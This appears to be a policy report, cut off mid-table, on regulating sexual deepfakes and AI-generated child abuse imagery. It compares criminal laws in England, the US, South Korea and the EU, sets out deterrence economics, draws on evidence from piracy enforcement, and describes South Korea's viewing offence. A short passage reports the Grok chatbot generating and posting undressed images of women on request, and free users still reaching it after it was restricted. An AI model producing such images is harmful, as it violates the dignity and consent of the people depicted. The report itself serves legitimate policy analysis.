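# Regulating the Consumption and Production of Harmful AI Outputs: Whom Should the Law Target?

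## Whom can the law act against when AI produces harmful content?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, video and sound on request, and some of this content is harmful enough to warrant legal intervention. The newest and most varied laws concern sexual imagery, mainly sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI CSAM). A sexual deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered sexual image or video of a real, identifiable person who did not consent to it. AI CSAM is AI-made sexual imagery of children, whether or not it depicts a real child. The two categories overlap when the victim is a real child, but the law treats them differently. Whether imagery of an adult is illegal depends on who the person is and whether they consented. Children cannot consent, and some legal systems ban sexual imagery of them even when the child is invented.

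A government that wants less of this material has to choose whom to act against. It can target producers, both the people who make the images and the businesses that supply the tools. It can target distributors, both the people who post or send the images and the platforms that host them. Or it can target consumers, who view, buy or keep the images. Drug policy involves a similar choice among makers, dealers and users, but few drug users can make drugs in a laboratory. Almost anyone can use a nudifier, an app or site that turns an ordinary photo of a person into a nude or sexual image, so the person who wants the image can now also make it.

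### One image, from model to viewer

Take an invented case. A man wants a nude image of a former colleague, and has a photo of her from social media.

Long before anyone makes a harmful image, a developer trains an image model on pictures gathered from the web. Nobody reviews these enormous collections by hand. Researchers have found pornography, non-consensual intimate images and in some cases child abuse material in several of them, according to *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a survey by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London. If the developer publishes the trained parameters, anyone can download, run and alter the model, which is then called open-weight. A small add-on file, trained on a handful of photos, can then teach the model one particular face. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 such add-ons for real people's likenesses available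 for public download. The law could hold the original developer responsible, or the person who made the add-on, or the platform that hosts the files.

The next possible target is the tool provider, the person or firm that develops or offers the model, app or site that generates the content. In this case, the provider runs a website that lets users upload images to a model. Such sites typically give away a few images and then charge, sometimes as little as a dollar each. Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* that these sites do not specify which model they run, so outsiders cannot tell which models and training sets produced the images. Anyone enforcing a law against model developers would therefore first have to prove which model a site used.

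The man still has to find the site. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue traced visits to the ten busiest sites and found that about half came directly, a quarter came from unpaid search results, and another 16 percent came from links on other websites. Social media, led by YouTube, accounted for under 4 percent, which was still 5.8 million visits in three months. Infrastructure suppliers are firms that host, advertise, list or take payments for such sites without generating or publishing the content themselves. They are also candidates for regulation, and they usually have a lot of lawful business to lose.

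The man becomes the creator when he uploads the photo and presses the button, and he is also the first viewer. If he keeps the image to himself, there is no distributor and the woman may never find out. The only laws aimed at users that can then apply to him are those against making or possessing the image. If he posts it, he becomes a distributor. The platform that hosts the post also becomes one, though in a weaker sense, because he chose the image and the platform may not know of it until someone complains. People who then watch, buy or save the image are viewers, and any of them who forwards it becomes a distributor too.

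Sometimes a single system occupies several of these places. In late December 2025, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot of the AI company xAI, to undress women in photos. The chatbot posted the results directly in the comment threads, so generation and publication happened in one step. Ding and colleagues use the episode to show why it helps to distinguish a model from its interfaces. On 9 January 2026, X limited the chatbot's image feature to paying subscribers, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same model by other routes. A rule that covers one interface may not restrict the model behind it. Grok is also a general-purpose tool, an AI system built for many uses that can produce harmful content, so a legislator cannot simply ban it as one might ban a nudifier.

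### How much of it there is

The available figures measure different points in this chain, and none of them measures the whole.

The best current figure for the tools is their web traffic. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue identified 181 websites that let users upload pictures of real people and get sexualised versions back. Together they drew an average of 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026. Of the 163 that were reachable from the United Kingdom on 1 April 2026, two checked that users were adults. The traffic figure is a poor guide to the number of victims, because it counts visitors rather than images, and someone who tries three sites may be counted three times. It also omits anything that an ordinary web search does not find. The institute infers that the market has grown since 2023, when the analytics firm Graphika found 24 million monthly visitors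 to 34 providers. That may well be true, but the comparison is weak evidence by itself because the later list has more than five times as many sites.

The usual source for AI CSAM figures is the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child abuse imagery online and works to remove it. Its *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found* (2026) reported more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) gives the figures as 6,310 and 4,512. Videos rose far more steeply, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025 (Internet Watch Foundation, 2026). Yet images and videos together came to 8,029 in 2025, only 14 percent more than the year before, according to the foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). If the two annual totals cover the same kinds of material,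 images must have fallen by about a third in 2025. Such swings may partly reflect where analysts looked as well as what offenders made, and the counts are best read as a minimum.

Report Remove is a British service that lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, it received 420 reports of images that the child believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026).

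### Five acts a criminal law can cover

Criminal law punishes acts, so the chain of actors has to become a list of things they do. Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, distinguish five:

1. creating the content;
2. possessing it;
3. distributing it;
4. creating or providing a tool or service that produces it;
5. creating or providing materials that train others to produce it.

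The first kind of crime is a creation offence, which applies even if the creator never shares the image. The second is a possession offence, the fourth is a tool offence, and the fifth covers material such as manuals and tutorials. The man in the example could commit the first three acts in one evening, and some statutes combine several of them into a single crime.

Applying the list raises two difficulties. The first is deciding who "creates" the content, since the customer, the site and the model's developer each do part of the work when a nudifier fills an order. Ding and colleagues observe that several US state laws punish creation without defining who in the supply chain counts as a creator. The second is that the list has no separate entry for infrastructure suppliers. The law can reach a payment firm, for example, only if a court or legislature is willing to treat its conduct as distribution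 or as providing a tool.

The table shows how four bodies of law treat the five acts. The EU column mainly shows what EU directives require member states to criminalize, because prosecutions take place under national law.

| Act | Person shown | England and Wales | US federal law | South Korea | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating | Adult | Yes | No | Yes | Only with later publication |
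| Creating | Child | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes | Yes, with an optional exception |
| Possessing | Adult | No | No | Yes, and viewing | No |
| Possessing | Child | Yes | In part | Yes, and viewing | Yes, with an optional exception |
| Distributing | Adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if public and likely to cause serious harm |
| Distributing | Child | Yes | Yes, within limits | Yes | Yes |
| Providing a tool | Adult | Yes | No | No separate offence | Product ban, no required crime |
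| Providing a tool | Child | Yes | No | No separate offence | Product ban, no required crime |
| Training materials | Adult | No | No | No separate offence | No |
| Training materials | Child | Yes | No | No separate offence | No |

England and Wales, which form one criminal jurisdiction, have the fullest column in the table, which Mai and colleagues trace through half a dozen statutes. The Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which include photorealistic AI images, and a 2009 act covers cartoons and other non-realistic pictures. A 2015 act contains the offence on training materials. For adults, Parliament criminalised sharing sexual deepfakes through the Online Safety Act 2023 and creating them through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 then added tool offences for both kinds of content. Such broad offences also put people who test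 AI systems for safety at legal risk, so the 2026 act lets the government authorise approved organisations to do that testing, under a scheme that is not yet running.

American federal law is narrower, partly for constitutional reasons. Mai and colleagues read the Supreme Court's decision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) as extending free-speech protection to wholly computer-made images, except those that are obscene or show an identifiable real child. Obscenity depends on context, which is why the table includes the words "within limits". A court asks whether the work appeals to prurient interest by community standards, is patently offensive, and lacks serious value. For images of adults, federal law criminalizes only distribution, under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025. A man who makes a sexual deepfake of a colleague and keeps it on his laptop has not broken that act, though he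 may have broken state law.

South Korea is the only one of the four jurisdictions to punish people for merely viewing sexual deepfakes of adults, under a 2024 amendment to its special act on sexual crimes. Its act on sex offences against children and young people covers depictions clearly recognisable as a child, so prosecutors need not identify a real child. Neither statute has a separate offence for tools or training materials.

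The EU cells come from two directives. A 2024 directive requires member states to criminalise, by June 2027, the publication of sexual deepfakes likely to cause serious harm. A 2011 directive, which long predates current image generators, covers realistic sexual images of children but allows member states to exempt some wholly synthetic ones that a person makes and keeps purely for private use. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* (March 2026) called for a new law, which EU legislators were then negotiating, to criminalise AI child sexual abuse material in all forms. In October the charity was still urging the EU to act.

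### Eleven technologies, and the few laws that mention them

Lists of criminal acts keep attention on people. Ding and colleagues looked at the machinery around them. From more than a hundred reports, court papers, articles and technical documents they drew up a map of 11 kinds of technology in five roles:

- **Creation:** training datasets, generative models, and the interfaces through which people use the models.
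- **Distribution:** the channels on which images appear, from social networks to dedicated sites.
- **Proliferation and discovery:** communities that help each other make deepfakes, search engines, advertising platforms and app stores.
- **Infrastructure:** developer platforms that host models and code, and critical services such as cloud hosting and domain names.
- **Monetisation:** payment processors.

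The researchers included a technology in the map only if several concrete sources documented its role. The map does not show how much each technology matters. It shows that app stores and payment processors both play a role, for example, but not which of them abusers could more easily do without. The researchers call for studies of how intervening at one point affects the rest.

"Regulating the Consumption and Production of Harmful AI Outputs: Whom Should the Law Target?" then uses the map to sort 63 state laws on sexual deepfakes from 44 states, all in place by early May 2026. The vast majority target individuals who create, solicit or spread the images. Only five, or 7.9 percent, explicitly target technology actors. The California and New York laws cover platforms and websites that carry the images, while the Arkansas, Tennessee and Texas laws cover the technology that makes them.

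Even the count of five may be too high. The Texas act creates an offence for individuals and deals with AI developers through an exemption. Mai and colleagues read Tennessee's act as covering tools designed to produce CSAM, so it does little for adults. On the other hand, the count omits a broader Texas AI statute that bans systems built with the sole intent of producing such content, and it predates a Minnesota law of May 2026 that forbids owners of sites and apps from letting people nudify others. Correcting for all of this would change the total by one or two, and the imbalance would remain.

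### Remedies without a prosecution

Several of these state laws are not criminal laws. A government has four main tools outside the criminal courts, and they mostly apply to companies rather than individuals.

A removal duty requires a platform to take content down, usually within a set time after notice. The TAKE IT DOWN Act allows 48 hours and makes the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, responsible for enforcement. Britain's Online Safety Act places a wider duty on platforms and search services, which must also take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering the material. A removal duty applies after the content exists and somebody has seen it.

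Product bans target suppliers by keeping a tool off the market, whether or not anyone can prove what a given customer did with it. The EU's and Minnesota's bans are of this kind.

Some states let victims or the attorney general bring civil suits. In New York, a victim can ask a court to order a website to remove an image permanently. In Arkansas, the attorney general can sue the provider or developer of image-generation technology that somebody used to make a sexual deepfake, if the company had no reasonable safeguards in place. The Arkansas law therefore would not cover a nudifier that nobody has used yet.

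In a site seizure, the authorities take control of a site's domain name or servers. They can do this without knowing who operates the site, provided the domain registry or hosting company is within their jurisdiction.

American officials have so far relied partly on persuasion with search engines and payment firms. Ding and colleagues report that 47 state attorneys general wrote to Google, Microsoft and Yahoo in 2025, asking them to steer users away from sexual deepfakes and the tools that make them. The attorneys general also wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies, asking them to find and cut off sellers of such images and tools.

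## How could a law at each point deter harm, and how would we know?

A law can reduce harm by deterring people through fear of the consequences, or by making the harmful act harder to carry out. When a nudifier loses its web address, even people who don't fear punishment can't reach it. Theories about whom to target differ largely in which of these effects they rely on.

### The expected penalty

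The standard economic account of deterrence treats crime as a choice like any other. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to get more from it than from spending their time on something else. The state controls two quantities in that calculation: the probability of conviction, *p*, and the size of the punishment, *f*, which Becker expressed in money. If the offence brings a gain of *Y*, and *U* measures how much the offender values an outcome, then the expected value of offending is:

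*EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)*

An offender is punished with probability *p* and then keeps the gain minus the punishment, *f*. Otherwise, the offender keeps the whole gain. Raising either *p* or *f* makes the offence less attractive. The expected penalty is *p* times *f*, so a 1 percent chance of a £50,000 fine and a 10 percent chance of a £5,000 fine both come to £500.

Of those two threats, someone who dislikes risk will fear the small chance of a ruinous fine more, while someone who likes risk will fear the likelier, smaller fine more. Experienced judges commonly believed that the chance of conviction deters more than the size of the sentence. Becker pointed out that, in this model, they could be right only if offenders like risk.

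The model also explains why governments are tempted to lengthen sentences rather than catch more offenders. Police and courts cost money, whereas a parliament can raise a maximum sentence with a vote. Becker showed that if offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those few very severely. Britain and America tended that way in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when sentences were harsh and offenders were unlikely to be caught. However, judges and juries may be reluctant to convict when the punishment is so severe.

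### Certainty of arrest

Later research mostly supports the judges. In the review *Deterrence*, Nagin, a professor of public policy and statistics at Carnegie Mellon University, singles out five convincing studies of the threat of prison. In California, people with two "strikes" faced 25 years or more for a third, and police arrested them about 20 percent less often than similar people with one strike. The threat did deter crime, but the researchers estimated that the extra imprisonment probably cost far more than the crimes it prevented. In Florida, offending hardly changed at 18, when people become subject to adult courts and their heavier sentences. Young men in a national survey knew that their risk of jail for car theft had gone up at the age of majority, by about five percentage points on average, but there was no convincing sign that they changed their behavior. Longer federal sentences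 for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either.

The fifth study was a randomised trial with people who had not paid court fines. The threat of imminent jail, even a short stay, got many of them to pay. Nagin concludes that a short sentence can deter people but adding years to a long one does little, and that the punishment has to be unpleasant but not draconian.

The evidence on policing is stronger. When researchers doubled patrols at randomly chosen trouble spots in Minneapolis, calls about crime fell by 6 to 13 percent. Nagin therefore narrows the old principle, arguing that the certainty of *apprehension* is what deters. Almost none of the evidence concerns the later steps of prosecution, conviction and sentence. Apprehension may deter partly because people can lose their standing with family, friends and employers through arrest alone, which may hurt far more than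 the sentence.

This last point fits sexual deepfakes well. A man arrested for making a fake nude of a colleague may lose his job whatever the court decides, so a modest penalty could be enough if arrest were likely. But Nagin attributes most of the deterrent effect of policing to officers' visible presence, and finds little evidence that better investigation after a crime makes arrest more likely. When German soldiers arrested the whole Danish police force in September 1944, robbery rose sharply but fraud was less affected. Making a fake nude at home is more like fraud than robbery, because a patrol would not see it. The likelihood of arrest may well matter online too, but the research does not show how to increase it there.

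### Making somebody else stop it

When the police cannot reach wrongdoers, the law can put pressure on people whose help the wrongdoers need. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) gave this strategy its usual name, gatekeeper liability. It applies to private parties who are neither the main wrongdoers nor the main beneficiaries but who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as a fraudulent company's accountants and lawyers.

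*Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse* (Hu, 2021) sets out Kraakman's four conditions for gatekeeper liability. Direct punishment must not be enough to deter the wrongdoers. The gatekeepers must lack sufficient reasons of their own to act. They must also be able to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost and to prevent it reliably.

A payment firm that serves a nudifier meets the first three fairly easily. The site's owner may be abroad and anonymous, the firm earns fees from the account, and the site advertises what it does. The fourth is doubtful, since the owner can look for a laxer payment firm. Hu describes the same weakness in data protection, where a wrongdoer can always try somebody less vigilant or more corruptible. A social network has more trouble with detection, because it may recognise a sexual image but cannot tell from the image whether the woman in it consented.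 Nudifier owners are not gatekeepers in Kraakman's sense, because the abuse is their business, but the developer of a general-purpose tool sold mostly for lawful uses could be one.

People have long disputed whether companies have enough reason of their own to prevent harm. According to Spier and Van Loo's *Foundations for Platform Liability*, American courts and legislatures assumed from the beginning that platforms did, and feared that liability would chill innovation and growth. But Hamdani's *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs?* argues that making an internet provider fully liable for its users' misconduct would lead to excessive censorship, because the provider's incentives diverge from theirs. For example, a platform that earns a fraction of a penny from a picture, and risks a large fine if the picture is unlawful, will delete it when in doubt, and the user who posted it will bear most of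 the loss.

Such losses count in identifying the cheapest cost avoider, the party who could reduce the harm at the lowest total cost to society. The concept comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's work on accidents. *Content Moderation and the Least Cost Avoider* (Rosenzweig, 2024) quotes his test, which is to look for the activity that "has most readily available a substitute activity that is substantially safer". For example, it may be cheaper to have one manufacturer build a safer ladder than to have every buyer climb more carefully.

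Rosenzweig applies the test to harmful content online, asking among other things who knows of the risk, who can act on that knowledge, and who would block the least lawful speech by mistake. By this test, web hosts are attractive but imperfect candidates. They know their customers, and those they wrongly refuse can go to another host, but so can guilty customers. Networks that only store copies of pages to speed up delivery are poor candidates, because cutting off a site makes it slower without removing it. Rosenzweig says the data for a quantitative comparison do not exist, so these are judgements.

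Taken literally, the test seems to make the creator the right target, since each creator can avoid the harm at no expense by not generating the output. But getting thousands of people to refrain is expensive. A nudifier's owner can stop them all at once by closing the site, and society loses almost nothing of value. For a general-purpose tool, the right target depends on how much lawful use a filter would disrupt.

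### Punishing the buyers

Supporters of targeting viewers usually argue that buyers pay for production, so if enough of them stay away, sellers will lose their income and leave the market. Sweden applied this reasoning to prostitution in 1999, when it made buying sex a crime but not selling it.

Economic theory gives some support to the argument for targeting buyers. If police arrest sellers while demand stays the same, the price rises and new sellers have a reason to enter, whereas if buyers drop out, the price falls and sellers have a reason to leave. Buyers may also be easier to deter, since many have a job and a reputation to lose and can stop buying without losing their income.

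The argument works only to the extent that money, or some other reward from an audience, keeps production going. It applies to a nudifier that charges for each image and to someone who sells deepfakes to order, and partly to people who post for attention or trade AI CSAM for more of it. It does not apply to a boy who makes a picture of a classmate to humiliate her, or to a man who makes one for himself. Free tools weaken the argument further, because a creator with no costs to cover can continue without customers.

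The theories give different reasons for going after the same target, and sometimes point in opposite directions.

| Target | Expected penalty | Gatekeeper liability | Cheapest cost avoider | Drying up the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Strong if few and traceable | Not applicable: they are the wrongdoers | Can refrain for free, but are costly to police | Weakens those who sell; misses those who create for themselves |
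| Distributors | People who post leave more evidence than people who keep | Platforms can block what they can recognise | Platforms, if they make few mistakes | A smaller audience means less reward |
| Tool providers | Strong at home, weak abroad | Suits general-purpose tools; nudifiers are wrongdoers | Nudifiers clearly; general-purpose tools if filters are cheap | Lose paying customers |
| Viewers | Weak if numerous and hidden | Not applicable | Can refrain for free, but are costly to police | The main target |

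### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using made-up figures, that 1,000 creators supply sexual deepfakes to 100,000 viewers, and that the police can pursue 500 cases a year. If the police pursue only viewers, each viewer has a 0.5 percent chance of being caught. If they pursue only creators, each creator has a 50 percent chance. With a penalty worth £10,000 for both groups, the expected penalty is £50 for a viewer and £5,000 for a creator. To give viewers the same expected penalty as creators, the law would have to threaten each viewer with a penalty worth £1 million, and the research on long sentences gives little reason to expect that to work.

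Deterring some people also raises the risk of being caught for the rest, and it does so more in the smaller group. If half the creators give up, 500 cases are enough to catch everyone who is left, whereas if half the viewers give up, the risk for the rest rises only to 1 percent.

Changing the inputs can reverse the result.

| Situation | Cases a year | People in the target group | Chance of being caught |
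|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers, investigated one by one | 500 | 100,000 | 0.5% |
| Creators, when few people can make images | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Creators, when almost anyone can | 500 | 80,000 | 0.6% |
| Creators, when only 20 are within reach | 20 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Viewers, from a seized customer list | 25,000 | 100,000 | 25% |

The third row is close to the situation nudifiers have created. When customers make their own images, there are nearly as many creators as viewers, so pursuing creators has almost no advantage. In the fourth row, most creators live abroad, so the police have capacity left for 480 cases against other people. The last row assumes that officers have seized a site's payment records and can send out fixed fines, each taking a fiftieth of the resources of a full investigation. Viewers are then the better target, if the records are accurate and the law allows such a summary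 procedure.

A high chance of arrest does not guarantee a large fall in harm either. If the 50 percent risk persuades 600 of the 1,000 creators to stop, but the other 400 make up three quarters of the lost output, the supply of images falls by only 15 percent. Targeting viewers would do better if it deterred more than 15 percent of them. A 0.5 percent risk seems unlikely to achieve that, while a 25 percent risk might.

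Closing a tool involves a similar sum. Displacement is the movement of an activity to another place, tool or time after one is closed off. Take a nudifier with 40 percent of all use, and let 70 percent of that use move elsewhere when it closes. Only the remaining 30 percent disappears, so total use falls by 12 percent:

*fall in total use = share of the closed tool × (1 − share displaced)*

With 95 percent displacement, use falls by 2 percent, and with 30 percent displacement, it falls by 28 percent. If an equal percentage fall in use or in viewing does equal good, a law that deters 5 percent of viewers does less good than the closure in the original case, but more good than the closure when nearly everyone finds another tool. Displacement is therefore one of the most useful numbers to know, and other markets give some idea of it.

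### What happened with pirated music and films

Online piracy resembles the trade in harmful images in that copies cost almost nothing, sites are easy to replace, and users sit at home. To reduce piracy, governments have tried both frightening users and closing sites, and economists have compared the results with those in countries or among people the measures did not affect.

In April 2009 Sweden targeted users with a copyright reform that suddenly raised the risk of being caught for illegal file sharing. In *Piracy and music sales*, Adermon and Liang (2014) compared Sweden with Norway and Finland before and after the change. Over the first six months, internet traffic, their indicator of file sharing, fell by 16 percent relative to the neighbours, and music sales rose by 36 percent. After six months the effect had almost gone. Adermon and Liang think this was probably because enforcement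 was weak. If so, users feared the new law until they saw how seldom anyone applied it.

France passed its own anti-piracy law, known as HADOPI, in May 2009. An agency would send two warnings to people who shared files illegally. After a third offence within a year, it could refer them to a court, which could suspend their internet account. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) used weekly iTunes sales data from the four biggest record companies to compare France with Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium. French sales were 22 to 25 percent higher than the comparison suggested they would have been without the law.

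French sales began to outpace those elsewhere in the spring of 2009, as press coverage and web searches about the bill soared. The law did not take effect until October, the first warnings went out in September 2010, and nobody had received a penalty by the end of the data in May 2011. At least for a while, people's beliefs about the risk evidently mattered more than the risk itself. But the agency also ran a public education campaign, and the researchers could not separate its effect from that of the threat.

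As a further check, the researchers looked at heavily pirated genres. Sales of rap and hip hop rose by 30 percent relative to the other countries, against 7 percent for classical, jazz and other little-pirated genres. One would expect this pattern if the law caused the increase, but with only five comparison countries, neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero on the researchers' own cautious test. The main result passes that test, but it covers only digital sales, about a fifth of the French market. The recording industry's trade body paid one of the researchers to present the findings and write a plain-language version.

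Closing a single site has had less effect. In *Catch Me If You Can*, Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert (2018) followed the browsing of 20,000 people in Germany and three comparison countries to study the unexpected shutdown of a major German platform for pirated films. They found that users quickly switched to other unlicensed sites. Their earlier paper, *Online Copyright Enforcement, Consumer Behavior, and Market Structure*, describes a significant but short-lived drop in piracy, after which the market was split among many more sites. That may make future enforcement harder.

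Police closed Brazil's most visited piracy site in November 2015. *From Bootleg to Binge*, an analysis of 2,557 internet users, shows that former visitors made 20 percent more visits to other pirate streaming sites and spent 61 percent more minutes on them. They also visited Netflix 6 percent more often, so the closure moved some people to a lawful service.

Britain's experience suggests that blocking pirate sites works better when many are blocked at once. Courts there ordered internet providers to block one major site in 2012, 19 in 2013 and 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, by Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, compares the three rounds. Blocking the single site did not increase the use of legal services. Users went to other pirate sites or to services that disguise a user's location. Blocking many sites at once reduced piracy overall and raised the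 use of legal subscription sites by 7 to 12 percent, according to Advanced Television's *Study* (2020), a trade-press account of the research. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues attribute the difference to the trouble of finding and learning to use a new site. In the worked example's terms, closing many tools together raises the share closed and lowers the share displaced.

The evidence from piracy doesn't show which side of the market the law should target. The Swedish and French studies mainly measured sales, while the studies of closures measured browsing, so their percentages are not comparable. Pirates also had legal alternatives. A person who wants a nude picture of a particular colleague has none, and could be either more persistent or quicker to give up as a result. Shame may also make fear of arrest a stronger deterrent for sexual images than for songs, which few people are ashamed of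 downloading. The studies do support the narrower conclusions that publicity can change behaviour before any enforcement, though the change may not last, and that closing one site among many mostly moves its users elsewhere.

### Why arrests do not measure deterrence

Governments tend to report arrests because the police already count them. Arrests show that a law is being enforced, but not that it deters people. The same is true of the figures South Korea has published since it made viewing a crime.

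Arrests rise when the police put more officers on the task, when a legislature widens an offence to cover acts that were previously lawful, or when more victims come forward, which a well-publicised law may encourage. But a law that deterred everyone would produce no arrests.

Arrests can even rise while a creator's risk of being caught falls. In the invented country, arrests of creators might double from 500 to 1,000 while cheap nudifiers increase the number of creators from 1,000 to 10,000. The police could then report a record number of arrests, even though a creator's chance of being caught had fallen from 50 percent to 10 percent.

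Dividing arrests by reported crimes does not solve the problem. As Nagin points out, that ratio leaves out the opportunities people passed up because the risk looked too high, and those are what deterrence consists of. Crime and punishment also affect each other, so a simple correlation cannot show which is the cause.

### What would count as evidence

It is better to measure the harm itself, by asking a random sample of people each year whether anyone has made or shared a fake sexual image of them. This survey would include victims who never went to the police but miss those who do not know about the images, so it would provide little information about images that a creator keeps private. Researchers can also ask potential offenders what they have done and how likely they think arrest is. People do not always answer honestly about crimes, but this is the most direct way to find out whether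 a law has changed the perceived risk.

Researchers can also count content, if they search the same places in the same way each time. Data on traffic to nudifiers are available quickly and by country, but they exclude models that people run on their own computers. Measured traffic can also fall just because users have begun to disguise their location. A fall in several of these measures is more convincing than a large fall in one.

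Any of these measures needs a comparison, because the technology is changing so fast. Suppose the number of fake images in a country rises by 20 percent in the year after a new law, while it rises by 60 percent in a similar country without such a law. The first country then has a quarter fewer images than it would have had without the law, even though the 20 percent rise alone would make the law look like a failure.

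A credible comparison group followed the same trend before the law, and the law did not affect it. For Minnesota's ban on nudifier services, researchers might compare visits from Minnesota with visits from neighbouring states over at least a year before and after the change. The comparison would fail if sites responded by blocking the whole United States, since the neighbours would then be affected too. It also helps if the change is abrupt and unrelated to the trend in the crime. A sudden site closure can meet that condition, and the 2025 shutdown of a large sexual deepfake site may be an example. A law passed during a scandal often does not, because cases may have been at a peak and about to fall anyway.

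The piracy studies suggest that the count should begin when the public first hears of the law, since French buyers responded months before it took effect, and continue well beyond the six months in which Sweden's reform seemed to work. It should also include rival sites, so that activity that moves to them is not mistaken for a reduction. Danaher, Smith and colleagues also reran their analysis as if each of the other five countries had passed the law instead of France. If a method finds a large effect in a country that did not pass the law, its result for the country that did deserves little trust.

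## What happened when South Korea made viewing a crime?

South Korea's law on viewing sexual deepfakes followed a series of scandals in 2024. One centred on Seoul National University in the first half of the year. Another followed at Inha University in August, and then cases came to light among school pupils. Members of Telegram chat rooms had been sharing fake sexual images of people they knew, according to The Korea Herald. By 6 September the education ministry had counted 617 victims in schools, including 588 students and 27 teachers, according to *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for a women's and family foundation in Gyeonggi Province.

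Police received 180 reports of deepfake sex crimes in all of 2023. By late September 2024 they had received 812 for the year, 367 of them since a special crackdown began on 28 August, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024). The amended act on sexual crimes did not come into force until 16 October.

### What the amended act punishes

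Under the old act, making a sexual deepfake was a crime only if prosecutors could prove that the creator meant to distribute it. The amendment removed that requirement (Moon, 2025, *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*), so a man who makes a fake nude of a former colleague now commits a crime even if he shows it to nobody.

The amendment also made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view a sexual deepfake that somebody else made. The maximum penalty is three years in prison or a fine of 30 million won, roughly US$20,000. The offence covers sexual images, video and sound that someone has altered or synthesised from a person's face, body or voice against that person's will. It also applies if the person agreed to the editing but not to the distribution.

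In a judgment of 30 April 2026, South Korea's Supreme Court, the 대법원 (2026), held that the crime of possession begins when a person takes control of a file, knowing what it is, and continues until that control ends. The defendant had saved 195 sexual deepfakes in 2019 and 2020, including one he had made of a fellow student, and still had them when investigators seized them on 16 December 2024. A lower court had acquitted him on this charge because prosecutors had not shown that he did anything further to keep control of the files after the law changed. The Supreme Court held that no further act was necessary, so anyone who already had such files had to delete them. The law could punish him only for the two months he kept the files after it changed on 16 October 2024.

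### How police find out who watched

A victim may discover an image and report it, but she usually cannot know who has seen it. Police tend to find viewers through a seller, a chat room or a device they are examining for another reason.

The largest group of buyers in the 2026 crackdown bought from a single seller. From 2023 until February 2026, a man in his twenties advertised on social media that he would make deepfake videos of his customers' acquaintances. Police arrested him and 112 men who had sent him photos and bought the results, according to a newspaper account of the crackdown, *아동 성착취물 2000개가 PC 안에…경찰, 사이버성폭력 사범 3430명 무더기 검거* (김, 2026). The seller led police to his customers, much as the seized customer list did in the worked example. But these men had chosen the victims and ordered the images, so they were closer to creators than someone who opens a video in a chat room is.

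Police can go undercover to enter closed chat rooms, and since June 2025 they have been able to do so when the victims are adults, not only when they are children. 채 (2026), in *‘AI 성착취물 유포’ 현직 경찰관 구속*, reports that police in Busan obtained a court's permission in December 2025 to enter a Telegram room under a false identity. The investigation led them to a serving police officer in Seoul, whom they arrested in September 2026. They allege that he made more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, reports that they also found he had about 5,600 illicit files, including roughly 2,600 deepfakes.

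Police also find files by accident while investigating other crimes. In May 2026 they arrested a man for stalking after he repeatedly sent photos of a former girlfriend to people she knew. They then found child abuse material and illegally filmed videos in his possession. A search like this can also uncover adult deepfakes, though neither kind of file in this case was one.

Police often need records from a foreign company to connect an anonymous account with a person. They sent 26,697 data requests to foreign messaging services and platforms and received about 15,466 responses, or 58 percent, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace*. Even a response may not identify anyone. South Korea has not joined the Budapest Convention, a treaty that helps police forces obtain electronic evidence from each other, although the Council of Europe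 invited it to in 2023.

All these methods work better against people who buy or keep files than against people who only watch, because buyers leave messages or payment records and collectors have the files. Someone who watches a video without saving it may leave a trace only on the platform's servers, and membership of a chat room does not prove that someone opened a particular video.

### The police figures

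Most of the national figures come from announcements by the National Police Agency or its National Office of Investigation. An "arrest" in these announcements means police identified and booked a suspect, and most suspects stay out of custody. Of the 1,438 people arrested for deepfake offences in the year to October 2025, police detained 72.

*Police crack down on teen deepfake crimes* (설) describes the April 2025 agency announcement that gave the two earliest arrest totals. The figures for the following crackdown come from Financial News' *Police Conduct Intensive Crackdown on Digital Sexual Violence* (2025). The 2026 arrest total has a weaker source, ThreatCluster's *South Korea Arrests 419 Suspects in Major Deepfake Crime Crackdown*. ThreatCluster is a news aggregator, and its piece summarizes a Seoul Economic Daily article. The summary attributes the number to the police but does not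 define it.

| Period | Police figure | Average per month | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to late August 2024 | 267 arrests | 34 | Deepfake sex crimes under the old act | 설 |
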